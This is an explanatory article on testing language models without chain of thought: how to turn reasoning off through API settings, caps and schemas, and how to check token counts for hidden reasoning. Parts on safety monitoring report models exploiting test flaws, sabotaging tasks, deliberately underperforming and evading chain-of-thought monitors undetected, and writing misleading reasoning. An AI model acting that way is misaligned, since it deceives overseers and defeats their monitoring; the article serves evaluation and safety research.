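# Testing AI models without chain of thought: how to check that no reasoning took place, and what the score measures

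## What a no-chain-of-thought evaluation is meant to show

A no-chain-of-thought evaluation tests how well a language model answers questions without writing out any reasoning first. The evaluator gives the model a set of problems and tells it to reply with only the final answer. Typical problems include arithmetic, competition mathematics, logic puzzles and questions about code, and the score is normally the share the model gets right. OpenAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and independent researchers have all run such tests.

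The score is informative only if the model skipped the reasoning, and a person who sees only the answer cannot tell whether it did. This is because of how a model produces an answer and how much of that process the person running the test sees.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce one token, the model's neural network runs once over all the text so far, which is called a forward pass. This gives a probability for each possible next token, and the software uses these probabilities to pick one. The software then adds that token to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. A one-token answer needs a single forward pass, while a page of text needs hundreds.

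Chain of thought (often shortened to CoT) is reasoning that a model writes out, token by token, before its answer. Given the sum 37 × 48 + 59, a model may write that 37 × 48 is 1,776 and that adding 59 makes 1,835 before it answers. The intermediate result is then in the text, where the model can use it when producing every later token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the written reasoning as a form of working memory. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks in which each forward pass moves information through a stack of layers from first to last. A result from the late layers can return to the early ones only through a written token, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. Serial depth, discussed later, limits how many such steps fit into one forward pass.

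At first, people got chains of thought from ordinary chat models by adding "think step by step" to the question. Reasoning models produce them without being asked. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good final answers, and the models learn to reason at length before replying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes this as "a long internal chain of thought before responding to the user". Reasoning tokens are the tokens that a model generates in this way, whether or not the user sees them. Many developers withhold the text or show only a summary. Reasoning is hidden when the evaluator receives neither its text nor a count of its tokens.

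Most evaluators use a model that runs on the developer's machines. The evaluator's program sends requests over the internet through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests and responses. A request contains the question, any instructions, and often a setting for how much the model should reason. The response contains the answer and usually a usage record, a list of token counts that the developer uses for billing. Some requests go through an intermediary, which may be a router that forwards requests to many companies' models, a cloud company that hosts the model, or a software layer that translates between formats. An intermediary can change both the request and the usage record.

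### Why anyone runs the test

The main reason to test models without chain of thought is safety monitoring. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, typically another language model, that reads a model's reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour, so that a developer can block the action or examine it more closely. Korbak and colleagues, some forty researchers from AI companies, universities and research institutes, argue for this kind of monitoring. Models that exploit a flaw in a test or sabotage a task have often written in their reasoning that they were doing so, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack".

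When a developer rewards only the final answer, nothing directly pushes the model's reasoning to look good, so it may contain intentions that the model's answers would never show. The older "think step by step" reasoning was part of the reply, so it was under the same pressure to seem helpful and harmless.

There is evidence that chain-of-thought monitoring works. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations with 24 test environments to compare monitors that read the chain of thought with monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Reading the reasoning was substantially more effective in almost every setting. The exceptions included a test of whether reasoning about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) shows up in the text, where monitorability was very low. By April 2026, OpenAI was already using chain-of-thought monitoring to catch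 misbehaviour, according to Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026).

All of this depends on the reasoning being in the text. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why it might be. A model may have a *propensity* to think out loud, meaning that it writes out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. Or writing may be a *necessity*, because the task is too hard for the model to do any other way. For safety, necessity is much more reliable than propensity. Training can weaken a propensity, and a model that can tell it is being observed might override one. But if a model cannot plan a sabotage without writing the plan down, at least part of the plan must be in the text.

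A no-chain-of-thought evaluation tries to measure how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which determines the tasks for which it needs a chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues call for such tests as capability evaluations of "latent reasoning", for instance of what a model can work out in a single forward pass. They expect fewer tasks to require a chain of thought as models become able to do more complex reasoning internally.

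Models do seem able to handle harder tasks without chain of thought than they used to. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* pointed to one likely cause in 2025, which is that a larger model does more computation for each token and so can do more of its reasoning inside the network. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks too. OpenAI found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and took this to mean that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. How reassuring that is depends on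 how hard those tasks can be. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) estimates that, without reasoning tokens, Astra solves about half of the tasks that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for the older GPT-5.5. The estimate is uncertain, for reasons discussed with the other published results.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish monitorability results in their system cards. When safety researchers said that Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text, Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-authored the paper making that request.

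A score of this kind is still only indirect evidence about monitoring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) treats no-chain-of-thought capability as one of two "imperfect proxies", along with how well a model can control what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI concludes from the two together that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. But a model may still write out its reasoning when it could solve the problem silently, and then the monitor loses nothing. The written reasoning may also be misleading, even when the model needs it to solve the problem. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK institute in which a monitor missed 19% of a model's violations when it read only the record of actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning.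 This is weak evidence, because OpenAI's account of the simulation gives neither the number of cases nor an explanation, but it concerns a weakness that a score on silent problem-solving would not reveal.

The argument also depends on whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues acknowledge is an open question. They think many do, particularly those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. If some do not, a model could cause them without writing out any reasoning, even with a modest score on these tests.

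### Three meanings of "no reasoning"

The claim that a model answered "without reasoning" could mean any of three things. One is never true, and some are easier to check than others.

An evaluator can confirm that no reasoning was visible by reading the response. This is weak evidence that none took place, because the developer may have withheld the reasoning or an intermediary may have removed it. Reading the response is still important because a model told to skip its reasoning will sometimes work through the problem in the answer itself. That counts as chain of thought even if the usage record shows no reasoning tokens.

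The tests aim to ensure that the model generates no reasoning tokens. Reasoning that an outside evaluator cannot see may still be visible to the developer, and OpenAI monitors its own internal use of Astra with the chains of thought included. If a model solves hard problems using reasoning that only the developer can read, the developer can still monitor that reasoning, whereas a model that does equally well with no reasoning tokens leaves no reasoning text for anyone to read. An evaluator who mistakes hidden reasoning for an absence of reasoning tokens will overestimate both what the model can do without them and how hard it is to monitor.

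A model does internal computation whenever it answers. Even a one-token reply takes a forward pass, in which every layer of the network computes a new set of values (its activations) from those of the layer before. This computation produces no reasoning tokens.

Without chain of thought, a model can do much more than look up a stored fact. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, most of them questions in which each step depends on the one before. To answer one of them, the model has to work out which inventor Belgrade's international airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra was right in all 20 attempts and Sol in 30%. In a longer version, which describes Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, Astra's accuracy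 fell to 70% over 50 attempts and Sol's fell to zero. When the model also had to identify the river from Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra's accuracy was 20%.

The API reported zero reasoning tokens for all 540 responses from each model. Subramani relies on that count, on the absence of reasoning in the output, and on the fact that Astra sometimes got the hardest questions wrong, which would be surprising if it were secretly writing out its steps. Accuracy also drops as the chain gets longer, which fits a network that is doing the steps internally and sometimes making a mistake. This does not prove that the network takes every step, and Subramani allows that Astra may reach some answers by a shorter route.

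### One question, three records

Suppose an evaluator asks a reasoning model three times for the value of 37 × 48 + 59 and tells it to reply with only the number. Each time, the model gives the correct answer, 1,835, with no visible reasoning. Only the usage records differ. The first shows zero reasoning tokens, the second shows 400, and the third has no reasoning token count.

The correct answer doesn't distinguish the cases, because sums like this are easy for current models with or without written working. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, both GPT-5.5 and Astra score 100% on a set of arithmetic problems under no-reasoning conditions.

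If the count of reasoning tokens is zero and can be trusted, the evaluator can conclude that the model reached 1,835 without writing any reasoning, since the reply contains no working either. This is a verified response, the kind of evidence the test is meant to collect. It shows that the model can do this sum without written reasoning at least once, but not how it does so. The network may have multiplied and added during the forward passes that produced the digits, or it may have relied partly on patterns from similar sums in its training data. The evaluator needs to check the token accounting separately to establish whether the count can be trusted.

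If the response used 400 reasoning tokens, the model reasoned before it answered, and the evaluator did not see it. The instruction to reply with only the number applied to the visible reply and did not stop the reasoning. The response is good evidence that the model can do the sum when it reasons, but no evidence about whether it can do it without reasoning. Nor does it show that the model *needed* the 400 tokens, since a model may reason at length about a sum it could have done at once. The only way to find out is to get an answer from it without the reasoning.

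If a response comes without a count of reasoning tokens, the evaluator knows only that the answer is right and that no reasoning was returned with it. The model may have generated no reasoning tokens or several thousand. The developer may not report the count for this model, or an intermediary may have dropped it. A missing count is easy to misread as zero, especially once a program has filled empty spreadsheet cells with zeros. Because the count is unknown, the evaluator should mark the response as unverified until a better record turns up.

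## Getting a model to answer without reasoning

An evaluator can try to stop a model from reasoning by changing a setting in the request, restricting the reply, or prompting the model with instructions or examples. Settings are the most reliable because they control the reasoning directly. Most restrictions affect only the reply, which comes after the reasoning, and the model may not follow instructions or examples. But several of the most capable models have no setting that turns reasoning off, so evaluators must use a less reliable method to test them.

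Developers are also removing the option to turn reasoning off from some newer models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 can run without reasoning, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 can't. The settings below are from OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation in late November 2026 and Google's in early September 2026, except where an older model is named.

### Turning reasoning off

OpenAI's reasoning models have a reasoning effort setting whose lowest value is `none`. GPT-5.1 was the first model to accept `none`, and according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, it does no reasoning at that value. Some models in the GPT-6 family accept `none`, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to use `low` instead on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

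Anthropic calls reasoning "thinking", and a request can set it to `disabled`. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists how each Claude model responds to this setting. Models that don't allow it return an error, so the evaluator finds out at once. Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 allow it only at high effort or below. Sonnet 5.5 rejects `disabled` but accepts `between_tools`, which turns off the thinking before the answer. If the request includes no tools, the response then contains only text.

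Google's Gemini 2.5 models have a thinking budget, measured in tokens. According to Google's documentation, setting it to zero disables thinking on 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3 models use thinking levels instead, and none of them guarantees that thinking is off.

| Developer | Reasoning can be turned off | No guaranteed way to turn it off |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-6 family) | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol |
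| Anthropic | Haiku 5.5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.5 to 4.8, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Haiku 4.5; Sonnet 5.5 through `between_tools` | Opus 5.5; Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Mythos Preview, 5, 5.1 and 5.2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 to 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 and 3.5 Flash-Lite |

The right-hand column includes many of the models that safety researchers most want to test. Subramani's tests indicate that Astra can answer without reasoning tokens, but it has no setting that turns reasoning off, so the evaluator has to rely on the token count to tell when it has done so.

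Evaluators can easily confuse a setting that stops reasoning with one that hides it. Anthropic's API has a separate `display` option, which is set to `omitted` by default on the newer Claude models. The response then contains a thinking block with no text in it, although the model has done all of its thinking and Anthropic charges for it. *Reasoning Tokens*, a documentation page from OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, describes a similar pair of options. An effort of `none` disables reasoning, while `exclude` only leaves it out of the response. An evaluator who picks the wrong option gets clean, short answers from a model that reasoned without restriction.

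Even when a setting really does turn reasoning off, a model can still work through the problem in its reply. Google Cloud's *Thinking* warns that with the thinking budget set to zero on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, "reasoning-style text might still be present" in the output. Restricting the reply can prevent most of this, so evaluators often need to combine an off setting with one of the restrictions below.

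### Setting the effort or budget to its minimum

If a model's reasoning can't be turned off, the next option is the lowest effort level it accepts. This makes reasoning shorter and less frequent, but the model still determines when it reasons. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that, at every effort level, models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Anthropic calls effort "soft guidance", and its models may skip thinking on simple requests.

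Google describes its lowest level, `minimal`, as equivalent to no thinking for most queries, but says the model may still reason a little on complex tasks. Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash return an error for `minimal`, and Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't support it either, so the lowest level on those models is `low`. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes the levels as "relative allowances", not strict token limits. In *Critical Feedback*, on Google's forum, one developer complained that Gemini 3 Flash often reasoned at `minimal` when the task didn't need it. This is only one user's experience, but it is consistent with Google's description.

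A small budget has the same weakness. The smallest budget on Gemini 2.5 Pro is 128 tokens, which is plenty to work out 37 × 48 + 59 and check the result. Google also notes that a model may go over its budget.

When a model on its lowest reasoning setting still reasons, it tends to do so on the hardest questions. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, and the model answers the easy ones directly but reasons briefly about the hard ones. If it gets everything right, it will appear able to answer the hard questions without reasoning. The average number of reasoning tokens over the whole test could still be small, because only a fifth of the responses contain any. The evaluator therefore has to check each response separately.

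### Starting the answer for the model

With a prefill, the evaluator writes the first words of the model's reply. A chat request is a list of messages from the user and the model, and a prefill is an unfinished final message in the model's name. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* explains that the response continues immediately from the end of that message. If the reply already begins "The answer is", the most natural next token is the answer.

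Claude 4.6 and later models, as well as Mythos Preview, reject a prefilled reply with an error whether thinking is on or off. Earlier Claude models accept one only while thinking is off. On those models, a prefill is a convenient way to stop the model from explaining its working in the visible reply, but it doesn't replace turning thinking off. Google Cloud's page describes prefilling and uses Claude Opus 4.7 as its example model, but according to Anthropic that model rejects prefills.

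Evaluators have more freedom with open-weight models, which they can run on their own machines. They control the model's entire input, so they can close the reasoning section before the model writes anything in it and start the answer themselves. They can also see every token the model generates.

A prefill can still fail after the model accepts it. The model may continue "The answer is" with "the sum of 1,776 and 59, which is 1,835", which puts the intermediate result before the answer. Stopping the reply after a few tokens prevents this.

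### Capping the number of tokens

A cap on output tokens limits the length of a response. On OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, reasoning tokens count towards the cap along with the answer, so a tight cap also limits reasoning. If the cap is C tokens and a complete answer takes a tokens, the model can have generated at most C − a reasoning tokens. For example, a complete four-token answer under a cap of ten leaves room for six reasoning tokens, which is too few for much working. This limit holds even if the developer reports no reasoning count, provided that the cap reaches the model unchanged and the developer enforces it.

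A model under a token cap can still start to reason, in which case it runs out of tokens and the evaluator gets no answer. OpenAI marks such a response as incomplete and notes that this can happen before any visible text appears, though the customer still pays for the reasoning. It recommends that developers first trying its reasoning models reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output, so a ten-token cap is far below normal use.

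Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that some requests that worked on Claude Fable 5.1 can run out of tokens on Claude Fable 5.2 before the model writes any text. These requests combine a small token cap with a line in the prompt asking the model not to deliberate. Claude Fable 5.1 usually complied with that line, but Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't at medium effort or above.

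Under a tight token cap, a model that reasons first gets cut off before it answers, and a missing answer is easier to notice than hidden reasoning. But the missing answers will probably be mostly on hard questions, and how the evaluator scores them can change the result. A loose cap gives little protection. If an evaluator allows 300 tokens so that no answer gets cut off, a model can use the spare tokens to do a good deal of arithmetic.

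### Restricting the form of the answer

An output constraint restricts the form of the reply, for example to a single number or a JSON object with certain fields. JSON is a common text format for structured data, in which `{"answer": 1835}` is an object with one field. The evaluator supplies a schema, which describes the fields and the kind of value each may hold. The major developers all offer this feature, usually called structured outputs.

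The method behind it at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, is constrained decoding. Take a schema that allows one field called "answer", which must hold an integer. The software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next at each point in the text. The generation then goes like this:

1. At the start, the grammar allows only an opening brace. The network runs as usual and gives a probability to every token, but the software sets the probability of every other token to zero. The brace goes into the text.
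2. The network runs again. The only permitted text is now the field name and the punctuation around it, so the software adds those in the same way.
3. The next token has to begin an integer. Suppose the network gives a probability of 60% to "Let", as in "Let me work this out", 30% to "18" and 10% to "17". The software bars "Let" and scales up the rest, which makes "18" 75% likely and "17" 25%.
4. After "18", the grammar allows more digits or the closing brace. Once the brace is there, the reply is over.

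The software repeats this check at every position, so a finished reply always fits the schema. The model can't begin with an explanation, even if it otherwise would have, because the software blocks every token that could start one.

On Claude, the grammar doesn't apply to the reasoning phase, so the model can still reason before it answers. *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a set of independent notes on Anthropic's documentation, records that the grammar constrains only Claude's direct output. Anthropic's list of supported features also suggests this, since it includes structured outputs on Claude Fable 5.2, where thinking is always on. Similarly, Google shows a schema in use with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI lists structured outputs among the features of GPT-6, although reasoning can't be turned off on either Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-6 Astra. If the schema applied to the reasoning too, these models would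 have no room to reason.

So a valid `{"answer": 1835}` can follow thousands of reasoning tokens. Even easy questions can trigger reasoning. In one of Google Cloud's code examples, a Gemini model uses 886 thinking tokens to solve x² + 4x + 4 = 0, which is easy to factor. If a schema had allowed only the number −2, the evaluator would have seen a reply of just a few tokens.

Some Claude models are an exception because a request can force them to call a tool, which is a function that a model calls by writing out its inputs in a fixed format. Anthropic states that the response then starts with the tool call and has no thinking block. An evaluator could define a tool whose only input is the answer and require the model to call it. This should work on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which reject `disabled`. It doesn't work on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or the later Fable and Mythos models, which reject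 forced tool calls.

### Reasoning inside the format

Once the hidden reasoning is off, a model can still reason in the reply if the format leaves space for it. The plainest case is a schema with a free-text field before the answer:

`{"explanation": "37 × 48 is 1,776, and adding 59 gives 1,835", "answer": 1835}`

If a JSON response has an explanation field before the answer field, the explanation is an ordinary chain of thought, and the model can use it when it writes the answer. Programmers often include such a field because it helps them understand the output. Moving it after the answer fixes the problem, because later text can't affect an answer the model has already given.

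Intermediate results can also appear in a format with no free text. In `{"product": 1776, "total": 1835}`, both values are integers, but the first is a step towards the second. Similarly, the early tokens of a long answer can help the model produce the later ones. A model asked for a computer program may define useful quantities in the first few lines, and a model asked to list every solution to a puzzle can use the first solutions to find the others. In such cases, some of the working is part of the answer, so no setting can remove it. The evaluator has to choose questions with short final answers or accept that the test allows some written reasoning.

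A one-token answer is the cleanest case because the model has no earlier part of the answer to build on. Multiple-choice questions work well, as do questions whose answer is a small number. A larger number like 1,835 may take two or more tokens, depending on how the model splits up digits.

When a model replies with a JSON object of 40 tokens and the answer comes at the end, the network runs more than 30 times before it reaches the answer, and each run can use the tokens from the earlier ones. If the schema fixes those tokens, they are only braces and field names and contain nothing about the problem, but they still give the network extra positions in which to compute internally. If the model can choose the tokens, 30 are enough to write out the product and the sum in full. Two tests that both report "JSON output, zero reasoning tokens" may therefore measure quite different abilities, and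 a reader needs to see the schema to know which.

### Worked examples and instructions

Worked examples are questions with answers that the evaluator puts in the prompt before the real question. If every example is answered with a bare number, the model is likely to reply with a bare number too. Worked examples can be used with any model that reads text, and they need no special setting. They work well for showing the model the form of the reply, including an unusual JSON layout. But they show only the reply, so a reasoning model can still reason for 2,000 tokens before giving a short answer that matches the examples.

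A prompt can explicitly tell the model not to reason, for example "answer immediately, without thinking", but whether this works depends on the model and can change from one version to the next. Claude Fable 5.1 usually followed the line "answer directly without deliberating". In Anthropic's tests, the same line did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort and above, and Anthropic advises developers to delete such lines and lower the effort level instead. An evaluator who reused the older model's prompt could have collected answers that involved reasoning and wrongly attributed any improvement to the new model's ability to answer without reasoning.

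OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) tested more broadly how well models follow instructions about their own reasoning. It introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the chain of thought, such as to write only in lowercase, to avoid certain words related to the problem, or to add a given word to every sentence. Across 13 reasoning models, the reasoning followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time.

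The models generally interpreted the instruction correctly. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking it, then kept breaking it. Larger models complied somewhat more often, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced compliance. In one small open model, compliance fell by more than a factor of ten during training. Telling models they were being observed raised compliance slightly. OpenAI also used an automated search for better prompts, but the improvements carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

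OpenAI has since reported a much higher figure for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9% on chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens. The comparison is imperfect, because models control short reasoning better than long reasoning and the March range is not for chains of that length. Still, the large gap suggests that these models' poor control over their reasoning was not permanent.

These figures measure whether a model can change how it writes its reasoning. None of the example instructions asks it to leave the reasoning out. That might be easier than writing 1,000 tokens in lowercase, since many models already skip reasoning on simple questions, or harder, if training has made reasoning almost automatic on difficult ones. So an evaluator can't take 60.9% as the chance that Astra will obey an instruction not to reason. The study does show that a model may understand an instruction about its reasoning and still fail to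 follow it, so telling a model not to reason isn't evidence that it didn't.

### When the format lowers the score

Restrictions on the reply can also make a model look less capable without chain of thought than it is. Developers train reasoning models to think before replying, so the models may rarely have had to answer immediately in an unusual format during training. Some of their errors may then come from the format rather than the difficulty of the question.

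Turning thinking off can disturb more than a model's reasoning. Anthropic reports that, with thinking off, Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes tool calls as plain text or includes internal formatting tags in its reply, and Haiku 5.5 can skip a tool call it needs if the request also asks for JSON. Anthropic gives no rates for these failures, and they concern tool use and formatting, so they don't show how many points a model would lose on a mathematics test.

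Constrained decoding could cause errors of its own. In the worked example, the network's most likely output was the start of an explanation, but the software restricted it to digits. The most likely digit may still be the network's best answer, but this is not guaranteed, because the network was mostly predicting something other than a digit. A schema can also rule out a format the model would otherwise use, such as a fraction where the evaluator expects a decimal.

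Evaluators often lower the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to make their results repeatable. But Google strongly recommends leaving it at 1.0 on Gemini 3 models, because lower values can cause looping or worse performance, especially on complex mathematics.

An evaluator can check for these effects by giving the model easy questions in the same format. If it fails sums it should know, the format is probably the cause. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, GPT-5.5 and Astra got perfect arithmetic scores, so having to answer immediately did not by itself stop them from answering correctly. The evaluator can also try two or three formats on the same questions, or add a few worked examples to make the format familiar. If the score rises with a more familiar format and the replies still contain no working, the lower score underestimated what the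 model can do without written reasoning.

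## Checking token counts and returned reasoning

OpenAI rejects a reasoning effort of `none` on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so an evaluator can find out only afterwards whether these models reasoned. Where a model has an off setting, the evaluator still needs to confirm that it worked. The evaluator can check the usage record, any reasoning the developer returns, the length of the answer and the response time.

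### What a usage record holds

Usage records from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show how many tokens a model read and generated, including reasoning tokens, but they don't all arrange the counts the same way.

OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* explains that reasoning tokens count as output even though they don't appear in the answer. In the Responses API, OpenAI's main interface for these models, the `reasoning_tokens` field gives their number. A sample record from OpenAI has 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, for a total of 1,261. Of the output tokens, 1,024 are reasoning, which leaves 162 for the answer and everything else.

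Anthropic uses the same arrangement and calls the field `thinking_tokens`. The example in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* has 348 output tokens, of which 312 are thinking. The count covers the full reasoning, even if the customer receives only a summary or no text. If a program receives the response in pieces as the model writes it, the thinking count comes only with the last piece, so a program that saves the usage record earlier will not have it.

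Google reports answer tokens in `candidatesTokenCount` and reasoning tokens separately in `thoughtsTokenCount`. Google's reference page for programmers, *thoughtsTokenCount property*, describes the reasoning tokens as "tokens of thoughts". The price depends on the sum of both counts.

| Developer | Output count | Reasoning count | Does the output count include reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Responses API) | `output_tokens` | `reasoning_tokens` | Yes |
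| Anthropic | `output_tokens` | `thinking_tokens` | Yes |
| Google | `candidatesTokenCount` | `thoughtsTokenCount` | No |

### Reading the reported count

The simplest check is to read the reasoning token count for every response. The budget in the request doesn't show how many tokens Claude used, because Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes a budget as a target, and Claude may stop well short of it.

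A count above zero almost always means that the model reasoned, although very small counts are hard to interpret. In *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Ben_B (2026) lists two chess moves for which GPT-5.6 Terra used 11 and 13 reasoning tokens, which is too few to analyse a position in any depth.

A count of zero doesn't rule out reasoning in the visible answer, and it is reliable only if the model's developer counted correctly. A missing count is harder to interpret. *Gemini-3.1-pro-preview*, a post on Google's forum, reports that the model's thought count appears at medium and high thinking levels but not at low. Software often leaves out fields whose value is zero, so the model may have skipped thinking on those requests. It may also have reasoned without the count being returned.

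### Adding up a Gemini record

Another check is to subtract the parts of a record from its total. *Batch Prediction*, also a developer's forum post, includes this record from Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Field | Tokens |
|---|---|
| `promptTokenCount` | 225 |
| `candidatesTokenCount` | 77 |
| `thoughtsTokenCount` | 641 |
| `totalTokenCount` | 943 |

Suppose a program reads only the prompt and the answer, as it might if its programmer was used to OpenAI's format. It finds 225 + 77 = 302 tokens and misses the 641 thought tokens, which are about two thirds of the total. The evaluator sees a 77-token answer and no sign of reasoning. But if the program also saved the total, the evaluator can recover the missing number:

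943 − 225 − 77 = 641

Subtracting the prompt and answer tokens from the total can reveal reasoning even when the record has no reasoning count. One developer who reached Gemini through an interface that imitates OpenAI's got a record with 15 prompt tokens, 18 answer tokens and a total of 175, which left 142 tokens unaccounted for, according to *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*. Such a gap can also come from other tokens included in the total, such as text from tools, so the evaluator should check every field in the record before concluding that the model reasoned.

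The same subtraction can't detect reasoning in OpenAI's records, because the output count already includes reasoning tokens. In OpenAI's sample, subtracting 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens from the total of 1,261 leaves zero, even though the model used 1,024 reasoning tokens.

A gap of zero on a Gemini record can also be ambiguous. *Batch Prediction* gives a second record, from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at the `minimal` level, with 967 prompt tokens, 126 answer tokens and no thought count. The total is 1,093, exactly the sum of the prompt and answer tokens. But the response contains a thought signature, an encrypted representation of the model's reasoning, which the developer took as proof that the model had thought. The signature may not prove this, because Google's *Gemini 생각*, a Korean guide to another of its interfaces, explains that a thought step there always has a signature, even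 when the model reasons only minimally. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite may have generated no thought tokens, or Google may have left them out of both the count and the total. An evaluator with only this record should treat the response as unverified.

### Subtracting the visible answer from the output

If a model's output count includes reasoning, the evaluator can subtract the number of tokens in the visible answer from it. Counting those tokens takes a program that splits text the same way the model does, called a tokenizer, such as OpenAI's tiktoken. If the output count is 404 and the visible answer, "1,835", takes four tokens, the model generated 400 tokens that the evaluator did not see. This method can reveal reasoning when the reasoning count is missing, or cast doubt on a reported count of zero. It doesn't work with Google's answer count, which excludes reasoning tokens.

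Formatting is the most common cause of false alarms. Some models generate tokens that mark where a message or a tool call begins and ends. OpenAI includes these in the output count but may not list them separately, so the count can exceed the visible answer even when there are no reasoning tokens. In *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, a developer asked o4-mini to say hello world. The record showed 214 output tokens, of which 192 were reasoning tokens. tiktoken counts the answer, "Hello, world!", as four tokens, so 18 of the remaining 22 were unexplained.

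A complete chain of thought can be only about 18 tokens long. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study of how many tokens models use for reasoning, includes an example from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When the model was asked which continent Brazil is on, its reasoning repeated the question and gave the answer, in 12 words. A chain that short could be hard to distinguish from formatting.

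The evaluator can reduce this uncertainty by measuring the usual excess on easy questions. OpenAI warns that the excess varies with the model and the form of the response, so the easy questions should be run with the same model and reply format as the test. If the excess is 18 tokens on every question, it probably comes from formatting, but if it rises from 18 on easy questions to 60 on hard ones, the model is probably reasoning on the hard ones. This comparison would miss a short chain of thought that was the same length on every question.

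The evaluator should also request only one answer at a time. OpenAI charges for every answer when a request asks for several, and for all the extra work its pro mode does on each question.

Errors in the output count can cause a much larger false alarm. Ben_B runs chess games between language models and asks for one move at a time. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra replied to one request with the four characters "d1d4". The record showed 21,064 reasoning tokens and 466,818 output tokens.

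Ben_B and another user, dogleg, worked out a likely cause. GPT-5.6 returned its reasoning in several parts, and the output count seemed to include the running total again after each part. If a model uses R reasoning tokens in k equal parts and the answer takes V tokens, the correct output count is V + R. The running totals add up to R(k + 1)/2, so the reported count would be:

V + R + R(k + 1)/2

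In one of dogleg's tests, R was 3,624, k was 7 and V was about 4. The formula gives 18,124, which exactly matches the record. Across 710 of Ben_B's requests, a version without V had a median error of 2.6%. OpenAI's support staff passed the reports to a specialist team but did not confirm the cause in the thread. If the formula is right, the error inflates the reasoning count only when some reasoning took place, because the extra term is zero when R is zero.

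### Looking for reasoning text

If a response includes reasoning text, the model almost certainly reasoned. The absence of reasoning text is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return at most a summary of the reasoning, and often only on request.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how much reasoning the readable text can leave out. The prompt is a question about the capital of France, with reasoning effort set to low and a summary of the reasoning requested. According to the summary, the model considered mentioning the city's history, art and culture before settling on a short answer. Without the summary, the only readable text would have been "The capital of France is Paris."

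With Claude, the evaluator can learn more from whether a thinking block is present than from the text inside it. Anthropic omits the block when the model skips thinking, so even an empty block is a sign that it reasoned. A program that checks for blocks must also count those of type `redacted_thinking`, in which Anthropic has encrypted the reasoning for safety reasons. When the model uses tools, this check can cause false alarms, because several Claude models write short progress updates for the user that also arrive in thinking blocks.

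Asking the model to reveal its reasoning in the reply is a poor alternative because it encourages the model to write out the reasoning that the test is meant to prevent. Several newer Claude models may also refuse.

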